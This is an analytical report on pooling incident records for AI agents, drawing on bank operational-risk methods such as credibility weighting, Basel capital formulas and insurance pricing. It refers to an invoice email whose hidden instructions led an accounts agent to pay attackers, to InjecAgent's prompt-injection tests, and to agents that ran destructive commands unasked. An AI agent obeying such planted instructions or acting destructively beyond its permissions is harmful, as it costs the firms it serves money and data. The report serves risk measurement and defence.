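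We know exactly how many test runs there were, so we can calculate rates from them, but only for the dangers that the testers included. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output. The tests cover only three of the twelve kinds of agent and component in the registry. Because they all involve an attacker, they can't supply a rate for an agent that misreads an account number when nobody is trying to deceive it.

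For deployed agents, a rate also has to refer to a particular job. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) argues that insurers should not price an agent's risk by model alone, since an action that is harmless for an analyst with read-only access could be catastrophic in a financial workflow. Its unit of analysis is an episode, which links one customer, one task and the log of what the agent did. In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but it is plausible that uniform pricing overcharges low-risk customers and undercharges some riskier ones. The paper concludes that records are comparable only when the agent has a defined role with limited permissions,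 which a general-purpose agent lacks.

For the accounts pool, the best basic unit is probably one invoice processed. Members could also count the invoices emailed from outside the firm, which are the ones that could contain hidden instructions. They would need to submit these counts every quarter, including quarters with no incidents. If a firm reports only when something goes wrong, the pool will miss most of that firm's successful work and overestimate the incident rate.

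### Adjusting losses for the size of the firm

To estimate how much incidents cost as well as how often they happen, the pool has to decide whether a €60,000 theft at a small firm helps predict what a large one might lose. In *External loss data helps*, Cope and Wills use the ORX database to question some bankers' argument that because every bank is unique, its losses must be unique too.

The simplest adjustment would be to assume that losses grow in proportion to the firm, but the evidence from banks is against it. Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa (2000), in *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?*, fitted the formula

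*L* = *R*^*a* × *F*

where *L* is the loss, *R* is the firm's revenue and *F* stands for everything else. If *a* were 1, doubling the revenue would double the loss. They estimated *a* at 0.15 with one method and 0.23 with another. At those values, a firm with ten times the revenue would expect a loss only 1.4 to 1.7 times as large. The €60,000 theft would become roughly €85,000 to €102,000, instead of €600,000.

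Revenue explained only about 5% of the variation in the size of losses. Shih and colleagues suspected that most of the rest came from the type of business, the competence of management and the quality of controls. In *An econometric model to scale operational losses*, Na, van den Berg and colleagues (2006) also found that losses scaled as a power of revenue, though they used the revenue of individual business units.

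A bank's size may matter more for the very largest losses. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found no significant link between a bank's size and how common extreme losses were, but *A scaling model for severity of operational losses using generalized additive models* (Ganegoda and Evans, 2012) found a strong one. In its model, losses at very large banks can be so extreme that the average has no finite value. One new loss can then greatly change the average, however many losses the bank has already recorded.

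Estimating one effect for all losses could miss this pattern. Cope and Labbi (2008), in *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators*, therefore used quantile regression on the ORX data to estimate the effects of firm size and region separately for small, typical and large losses. They also developed a way to allow for ORX's reporting threshold. Cope and Wills, in *Not all are created equal*, consider the influence of a bank's size, region and type of business. They expect a small European retail bank to differ most from a large American investment bank, and less from a small retail bank in another region.

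Large firms can lose a lot in total even if the size of each loss rises slowly with firm size, because they may also have more losses. Curti, Mihov and Frame (2018), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, found that the largest American banks lost more per dollar of assets than other large banks, mostly through faulty products and failures to meet obligations to clients. Because firm size can affect the number of incidents and the cost of each one differently, the pool should estimate them separately.

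A firm's revenue is probably a poor guide to the cost of an agent incident. A large firm whose payment tool has a €5,000 limit may lose less than a small one with no limit. The pool would do better to record the most the agent could have paid and compare losses among firms with similar limits. This seems consistent with Shih and colleagues' suspicion that controls matter more than size, though nobody has tested it on agent losses.

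Some groups of losses should stay separate even after an adjustment. Cope's *Modeling Operational Loss Severity Distributions from Consortium Data* allows a simple rescaling to align different groups of ORX losses before combining them. If one group's losses are about twice as large as another's at every level, halving them makes the groups match. If the groups have similar typical losses but very different extreme ones, no single factor will align them, and combining them would give a misleading estimate for both.

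### Combining a firm's record with the pool's

Suppose the pool's records suggest a rate of 0.5 incidents per million tasks, but one member has had 3 in its first million. Neither 0.5 nor the firm's own rate of 3.0 is a sensible estimate for that firm, because the incidents could be due to bad luck or to a real problem, such as a payment tool with no limit. If every firm had a true rate of 0.5, each would have a 1.4% chance of three or more incidents in a million tasks, so about one firm in a pool of 80 would have that many by luck alone.

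Actuaries have long handled this with credibility theory, which calculates how much weight a firm's own experience deserves. Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, applied it to banks' operational losses, partly because banks were often combining rates with weights that experts had simply chosen. In the notation used here, their estimate for one unit is

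combined rate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × pool rate

with

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the firm's exposure, in this case 1 million tasks, and *k* is the exposure at which the firm's record and the pool's rate deserve equal weight. It equals the average rate divided by the variance of the true rates between firms. If the variance is 0.125, *k* is 0.5/0.125, or 4 million tasks. The firm's own record then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and its combined rate is

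0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 incident per million tasks

The same answer comes from imagining that the firm had completed another 4 million tasks at the pool's rate. It would then have had 5 incidents in 5 million tasks.

The weight changes with the amount of evidence and with how much firms differ:

| Firm's own record | Value of *k* | Weight on own record | Combined rate per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
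| 3 incidents in 1 million tasks | 4 million | 20% | 1.0 |
| No incidents in 1 million tasks | 4 million | 20% | 0.4 |
| 48 incidents in 16 million tasks | 4 million | 80% | 2.5 |
| 3 incidents in 1 million tasks, in a pool whose firms differ more | 1 million | 50% | 1.75 |

A firm with no incidents still gets an estimated rate above zero, which helps correct the assumption that an agent is safe because it caused no incidents in a year.

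Credibility weighting also helps estimate the size of losses. Bühlmann and colleagues give an example of a bank with ten categories of loss, each with ten losses above $1 million. When they used only a category's own losses to estimate its average, the fitted curves implied averages from about $1.2 million to $4.6 million. The highest figure came from a category that happened to include one loss of $9 million. After they combined each category with the rest of the bank and with assumed industry figures, the range narrowed to between $1.2 million and $1.6 million.

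The main objection is that the method can make a badly run firm look better than it is. If the firm with three incidents has an unlimited payment tool and most other members have limits, its estimated rate should not move so far towards theirs. Bühlmann and colleagues let experts specify such differences in advance. Suppose experts judge that a firm without a limit can be expected to have twice the pool's incident rate. Each of its tasks then counts as two, so it has had 3 incidents in the equivalent of 2 million tasks. Its own record gets a weight of one third, and the estimate rises from 1.0 to about 1.7 incidents per million actual tasks. The experts could be wrong, but readers can see what they assumed.

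Experts can also contribute their own estimates. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) starts with a range of plausible rates from industry data, then updates it with a bank's losses and its experts' opinions. It suggests that regulators could ideally calculate the industry figures and give the same ones to every bank. For agents, the pool's managers could do this if enough firms provided independent evidence.

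### When many firms use the same model

The credibility calculation assumes that different firms' rates are independent, which is doubtful if the firms use the same model. If a flaw in the model makes one firm's agent obey hidden instructions, it will probably do the same at other firms, and ten reports of the problem will contain much less information than ten unrelated reports.

Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size. If *n* firms have equally variable results, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the effective number of independent firms is

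*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten firms and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. All forty-one firms in the invoice case would give just under 2. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Records from a pool of a thousand firms using the same model could still provide little information about how a different model would behave.

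A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but one of Jiang and Colditz's studies suggests it is plausible. They gave 106 agents the same 20 data-analysis tasks, and 30% of the answers were wrong or missing. If agents' mistakes were unrelated, one agent would be right and the other wrong in about 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Among pairs with the same model and the same task, this happened in only 19%, which implies a correlation of roughly 1 − 19/42, or 0.55.

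Part of this resemblance must come from the tasks, since many agents will fail a hard task whatever their model. Failures at two firms that use the same model but have different suppliers and invoices would probably be less correlated. But an attacker who sends the same email to both firms gives their agents the same task, so the correlation could be high for the incidents that matter most to a pool.

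Records from the same source can also depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues first treated every record as independent and calculated a 95% interval of 20–29% for the share of agent-acted records with actual harm. When they resampled whole websites instead, the interval widened to 15–38%. About 50 independent records would give an interval that wide, although the calculation used 336. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because records on different websites can describe the same campaign.

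Banks seem to have less of this problem, at least among the losses within each bank. In *Observed correlations and dependencies among operational losses in the ORX consortium database*, Cope and Antonini found little evidence of strong correlations between quarterly losses in different business lines and event types, and only slight evidence that extreme losses coincided. They did not compare firms that shared a supplier, so their findings offer limited reassurance to banks that now use the same model for several jobs.

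Shared failures also limit what a pool can do for an insurer. Normally, the average loss per firm becomes more predictable as more firms join. Xu and colleagues consider a portfolio in which a common failure, such as a bad model update, happens with probability *q*. As the number of firms grows, the variance of the average loss falls only to

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

where *S* is the expected loss per firm if the common failure happens and *I* is the expected loss if it does not. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an update that costs every firm €60,000, and that a firm otherwise expects to lose €100. The average expected loss is about €700 per firm. However many firms join, its standard deviation stays near €6,000. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for such losses, as well as accurate prices for individual customers.

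To estimate rates, the pool could add the AI model as a level. Bühlmann and colleagues already use several levels, combining categories of loss within a bank and then banks within an industry. The pool could similarly combine firms that use the same model, then combine models. A firm's estimate would draw mainly on other firms that use its model, and each model would count as one source of evidence about models in general. Because there are only a few leading developers, this top level would have very little data, so the estimate for a new model would rightly be uncertain.

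Bühlmann and colleagues also suggest modelling a shock that hits many categories at once as a separate process. In the invoice case, the pool would count parent events to estimate how often a hostile email reaches many firms, then use the linked occurrences to estimate what share of the exposed firms lose money.

### When records go out of date

A rate can accurately describe a version of an agent that people no longer use. An update may train the model to ignore hidden instructions, or it may cause mistakes with invoices that the old version handled well.

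Banks' records appear to stay useful for longer. Curti and Migueis, two Federal Reserve economists, found that a bank's past losses, especially their frequency, help predict its exposure to large future losses. A payments department usually changes gradually. Even so, Bühlmann and colleagues point out that their model has no time component and call for versions in which risks change over time.

One remedy is to give older evidence less weight. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) does this in a model of when a person should take over work from an AI system, in which past incidents affect the predicted risk less as time passes. Analysts who pool records would have to discount the tasks at the same rate as the incidents. Suppose a firm had 3 incidents in a million tasks a year ago and none in a million tasks this month. Equal weights give a rate of 1.5 per million. If evidence loses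 half its weight every six months, the year-old record counts for a quarter, which leaves 0.75 incidents in 1.25 million tasks, or 0.6 per million. Discounting only the incidents would give 0.375 per million and make the agent look safer than the evidence suggests.

Fading old records gradually works when change is gradual, but a model update happens on a particular date. It would be better to record the model version with every incident and task count, and to reduce the weight of older versions when a new one arrives. In the earlier example, suppose the pool's rate of 0.5 came from an old version and the firm's three incidents came from the new one. If the analysts gave the old rate the weight of 1 million tasks instead of 4 million, the firm's estimate would rise from 1.0 to 1.75.

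The size of that reduction is a judgement, but firms could test it by replaying old attacks against the new version. If the old version obeyed the invoice email in 80 runs out of 100 and the new one obeys it in 2, old records of such thefts are a poor guide to the new version's behaviour. If the new version still obeys it in 75, the records remain useful. Replaying old attacks would not reveal new weaknesses, so a good result would justify giving the old thefts less weight, but not assuming a low overall rate.

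Other parts of a record, such as evidence about permissions and supervision, may remain relevant through several versions of the model, because updating the model does not put a limit on the payment tool or log the operator out. A pool that stored only a total for each model would lose most of this evidence.

New records, by contrast, may have incomplete costs. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* reports that significant losses can keep growing for years after a bank first reports them. If the pool compares this quarter's thefts with those of two years ago, the recent ones may look cheaper only because the legal bills have not arrived. Counts in public collections can also be incomplete. The registry's records for 2026 stop on 5 September, so a lower total for that year would not mean that agents had improved.

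Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing incidents at the same age. If earlier thefts had cost an average of €40,000 after three months and €60,000 in the end, analysts could multiply the three-month costs of this quarter's thefts by 1.5 to estimate their final cost. This factor may be out of date if the agent has changed since those earlier thefts, though legal bills and recoveries probably depend more on courts and banks than on the model.

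## What pooled loss records have been used for

Organisations have used loss and incident records to set bank capital, price insurance, check whether safeguards work and design tests. These uses differ greatly in how complete and accurate the records must be:

| Use | What the records must contain | What happens if incidents are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting capital against a once-in-a-thousand-years loss | Nearly all the largest losses, with accurate amounts | One missing loss can halve the estimate |
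| Pricing insurance | Amounts, causes and exposure for similar agents | If half the incidents are missing, the price may be half what it should be |
| Checking whether a safeguard reduces losses | Counts and exposure for firms with and without it | Little, if both groups miss the same share |
| Designing a scenario or a test | An accurate description of one failure | Some dangers go untested, but the tests that exist still work |

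### Why banks' capital models were unstable

The models that Basel II allowed had to estimate a bank's losses in a one-in-a-thousand year from only a few years of records. Operational losses also have heavy tails, so a few enormous losses can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

An invented example gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose a bank has 50 losses above €1 million in five years, or 10 a year, and the share of them above *x* million euros is (1/*x*)^*a*. With a curve like this, the worst years owe most of their total to one loss, so the capital requirement is roughly the loss that the bank expects once in 1,000 years. Setting 10 × (1/*x*)^*a* equal to 1/1,000 gives

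*x* = 10,000^(1/*a*)

If the bank estimates from its records that *a* is 1.5, it needs about €464 million. Its largest recorded loss would typically be about €17 million, so the bank is extrapolating to a loss about 27 times as large. Even if 1.5 is the true value, about a third of five-year samples would give an estimate below €217 million or above €1.3 billion. One more loss of €100 million, which the curve predicts about once a century, would raise the estimate from €464 million to about €960 million.

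Pooling helped with part of this. With 500 losses from ten similar banks, about two-thirds of estimates would fall between €360 million and €620 million. But each bank still had to judge how far the others' losses applied to it, and banks that judged differently could hold very different amounts of capital against similar risks.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed replacing all its earlier methods, and it finalised the new one in December 2017. According to ORX, the Committee wanted to balance simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk. The models were neither simple nor easy to compare. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), writes in *PS1/26* (2026) that the Committee had noted a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk weights. That complaint covered more than operational risk.

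### The formula that replaced the models

The new calculation has three steps:

1. The business component depends on the business indicator, a measure of the bank's size. It is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that.
2. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual loss over ten years, after recoveries.
3. The bank multiplies the business component by

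multiplier = ln(*e* − 1 + (loss component / business component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *e* is about 2.718. The multiplier is 1 when the two components are equal. For a bank with a business indicator of €2 billion, the business component is €270 million, and past losses would affect capital like this:

| Average annual loss | Loss component | Ratio of the components | Multiplier | Capital |
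|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €9 million | €135 million | 0.5 | 0.83 | €224 million |
| €18 million | €270 million | 1 | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | €540 million | 2 | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €72 million | €1,080 million | 4 | 1.56 | €421 million |

This formula is much steadier than the model in the earlier example. If the bank normally loses €18 million a year and then has an extra loss of €100 million, its ten-year average rises to €28 million and its capital requirement rises by 14%. The invoice theft, with a net loss of €35,000, would raise the requirement by only about €15,000.

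A bank can't lower its capital requirement by keeping poor loss records. If its data fail the Basel Committee's standards, it must use a multiplier of at least 1, and its supervisor may impose a higher one. Loss records pooled through a consortium no longer enter the calculation.

### Where past losses still affect capital

National supervisors may fix the multiplier at 1, which makes past losses irrelevant to the formula. In ORX's summary of national rules, Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses, while Australia, the EU and the United Kingdom do not.

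In the EU, where larger banks must still keep loss records, the new formula has raised capital requirements for operational risk. ORX's *Basel IV finalisation* reports that operational risk rose from about 10% of European banks' risk-weighted assets to about 13% in the first three quarters of 2025. The European Banking Authority had expected these requirements to rise by 34% at banks that had used their own models and by 23% at the others.

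The British rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also fix the multiplier at 1. ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* estimates that British banks' requirements for operational risk will be around 26% higher than under the current rules. The PRA has kept its rules on how banks build their loss data. It also assesses each bank to set an additional requirement, and past losses "form an important input" into that assessment, according to *Pillar 2A under the spotlight* by the insurance broker Howden.

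American rules are unsettled. In March 2026, three agencies proposed to end internal models for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Comments were due by 18 June, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). In May, Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) reported that the proposal had no deadline for implementation. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described the rules as proposals in late July, so for now the largest American banks have to keep using a kind of model that the Basel Committee has abandoned.

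It is also unclear how much American banks' past losses will count. A 2024 plan would have left them out of the formula. The agencies have since asked for views on using actual losses, according to a comment letter from the Risk Accounting Standards Board (2026).

### Whether past losses predict future ones

ORX summarises the PRA's three reasons for ignoring past losses in the formula. First, the multiplier rises more slowly than losses do, so it may respond too weakly to very large ones. Second, extreme losses are rare and unlike one another, so one is a poor guide to the next. Third, banks change, but the formula weights a loss from nine years ago the same as one from last year.

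Howden, by contrast, cites research that found past losses to be a robust indicator of the frequency and size of future ones. Curti and Migueis, the two Federal Reserve economists, reached a similar conclusion. The Federal Reserve still relies on loss history in its stress tests, which estimate how well large banks would withstand a crisis. Its *Operational Risk Model* proposed projecting operational losses mainly from a statistical distribution of losses, instead of averaging that projection with a forecast based on the economy.

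A bank that mistypes a hundred payments this year will probably mistype a similar number next year, but neither figure can be used to predict when a rogue trader will lose a billion. Past losses therefore seem more useful for comparing how well banks control everyday mistakes than for estimating a once-in-a-thousand-years loss.

Fixing the multiplier at 1 also removes a reward for good controls. Two banks with a business indicator of €2 billion must each hold €270 million in capital, even if one loses €5 million a year and the other €36 million.

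The PRA's third reason applies even more strongly to AI agents, because their models change often. A capital formula based on ten years of agent losses would mostly measure the risk of models that nobody uses any more.

### Insuring agents without a history of claims

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are hardly any for agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that waiting for claims would not help because agents change too quickly. As a precedent, the paper cites nuclear insurers, who estimated one serious accident about every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. That is encouraging, though reactors change far more slowly than agents.

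The plan suggests that insurers ask how much an agent can do without approval, who supervises it, and whether that person can explain its safeguards. They should also ask for test results, incident logs and evidence of how often staff override the agent. One check is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers:

- reading material from untrusted sources;
- using private data;
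- communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes.

The invoice agent reads strangers' emails, sees the firm's accounts and sends money, so it probably breaks this rule.

For the price itself, the plan gives a formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × shared-failure factor / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from similar losses that did not involve AI, and from tests in which people try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. They can estimate the probability of failure from ordinary performance tests and the exposure from usage records. The next two factors adjust for the agent's safeguards and the customer's industry. The shared-failure factor accounts for the chance that one fault affects many customers at once.

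Suppose an incident costs €60,000 and an accounts agent has 0.5 incidents per million invoices. A firm that processes 200,000 invoices a year would expect to lose €6,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 1.5 because the payment tool has no limit, by 1 for the sector and by 1.2 for shared failures, the result is €10,800. If it also wants a margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is €12,000.

The probability of an incident is the hardest part of this calculation. A test can show that an agent obeys 5% of hostile emails, but not how many a firm will receive. If the firm receives 10 per million invoices, the agent will have 0.5 incidents per million invoices. If it receives 100, the agent will have 5, and the premium should be €120,000. Insurers therefore need pooled records from real firms even if their tests are excellent.

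#### Prices based on what the agent does

Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task from the log of the agent's actions. Their software scores each action by how reversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, when it occurs and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. An action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, adds no risk. They then combine these scores with details of the customer and the policy to estimate the expected claim:

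*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

*p* is the chance of a claim, *v* measures how well the log supports attributing the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, and *C* is the policy's limit. E is the average over possible losses.

Suppose a policy has a €10,000 deductible and a €40,000 limit. A €60,000 theft would reach the limit. If the customer keeps 10% and *v* is 0.5, the insurer expects to pay €18,000 per claim. With one claim in 100,000 invoices, that costs €0.18 per invoice. Customers need good logs because weak evidence lowers *v*, making the insurer less likely to pay and the policy worth less to them.

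In the researchers' simulation, this method reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per task. This is weak evidence about real claims because both the losses and the prices depended on the researchers' own rules. Experts did accept 295 of 300 labels that the rules produced. In real coding logs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network that is harder to explain to customers.

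The same estimates can determine when a person should check the agent's work. Xu and colleagues would require a review only if the expected saving exceeds its cost. If a payment to a new supplier has a 1% chance of being a theft and a review costs €10, someone should check a €30,000 payment but not a €200 one. On 1,000 real coding logs, controls of this kind reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The researchers used their own rules to assign amounts of money to the losses, because insurers have no claims histories for agents yet.

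#### Why insurers need to count and attribute incidents

An insurer's payment can depend on how many incidents there were. A policy with a €10,000 deductible per event and no limit would pay €50,000 if the invoice theft counted as one event, but only €30,000 (€20,000, €8,000 and €2,000) if the three payments counted as separate events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, and suggests that policies define which AI losses count as one event.

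Attribution may decide whether the insurer pays. The plan recommends excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, since one defect could affect thousands of customers. According to the plan, nobody can apply this exclusion reliably without good logs. In the invoice case, even good logs might not settle whether the exclusion applies. The insurer could blame the model for obeying the email, the firm could reply that its own payment tool had no limit, and both would be right. A policy should therefore specify what happens when a model failure and a customer's mistake combine.

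### Whether shared records have reduced losses

The plan's clearest examples of shared records reducing losses come from outside banking. In anaesthesia, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists analysed confidential claims together and recommended safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15–25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Many experts consider the project a major reason for these declines, but better equipment and training also contributed.

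American car insurers fund an institute that shares data and publishes crash ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and the plan attributes much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up a body to pool incident data and inspect one another's plants. Serious incidents then declined sharply.

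In all three cases, people collected records, but they also identified a safer practice or design, checked who had adopted it, and gave companies a reason to adopt it. These examples are therefore evidence for a system of prevention in which the shared database is one part.

They are only indirect evidence about ORX, whose database does not reward a bank for improving its controls. A capital formula with the multiplier fixed at 1 does not reward this either. A drop in losses after a bank joined ORX would not prove that the data helped, because the bank may already have been improving its controls. A better test would compare banks that changed a particular control after studying the pooled losses with similar banks that did not.

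A pool of firms that use agents could run this kind of comparison, but it would need a lot of data. Suppose a payment limit halves the rate of misdirected payments, from 0.5 to 0.25 per million invoices. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the pool would need about 90 million invoices from firms with the limit and as many from firms without it. If 80 firms each processed a million invoices a year, and half had the limit, collecting that many would take more than two years.

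This comparison can still work when some incidents are missing. If both groups report only half of their incidents, the limit will still appear to halve the rate, although the pool will need twice as many invoices to show this. But if firms that adopt a limit also start monitoring more closely, they may find enough extra incidents to make the limit look useless.

### Turning incidents into scenarios and tests

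A single good record can help a firm even if nobody knows how common the problem is. A bank that reads about the invoice theft can ask how much its own agent could pay out before someone noticed. Its experts can then estimate the damage and decide whether to add a limit. British supervisors expect banks to do this kind of scenario analysis, with lighter requirements for smaller firms, according to Grant Thornton's *Pillar 2A Phase 1*.

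Researchers can use incident records to find gaps in their tests in the same way. Kumar and colleagues did this with InjecAgent, whose 1,054 prompt-injection tests combine 17 tools that an agent might use with 62 attacks. They matched the tools to the kinds of agent in their registry:

| Kind of agent or component | InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Office assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
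| Coding agents | 186 |
| The nine other kinds, including memory stores and groups of agents | 0 |

InjecAgent also has no cases like the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, in which agents ran destructive commands, published things nobody had asked them to publish, or lost control of a vehicle or robot. An agent that resists every attack in InjecAgent could therefore still delete a customer's database.

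This limits how people should interpret InjecAgent's results, but it is no reason to stop using it. Its designers set out to test how agents respond to hidden instructions, and the invoice theft shows why such tests matter. People also can't work out from the registry's totals how many tests each danger deserves. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in finding gaps, but other researchers can check the comparison from the cases.

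Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the agent's workload, the state of its surroundings, its permissions and its chances to recover from an error, to cover failures that don't involve an attacker. For an accounts agent, one test could use a genuine invoice with a smudged account number. Another could make the payment service complete a transfer but return an error message, to see whether the agent pays again.
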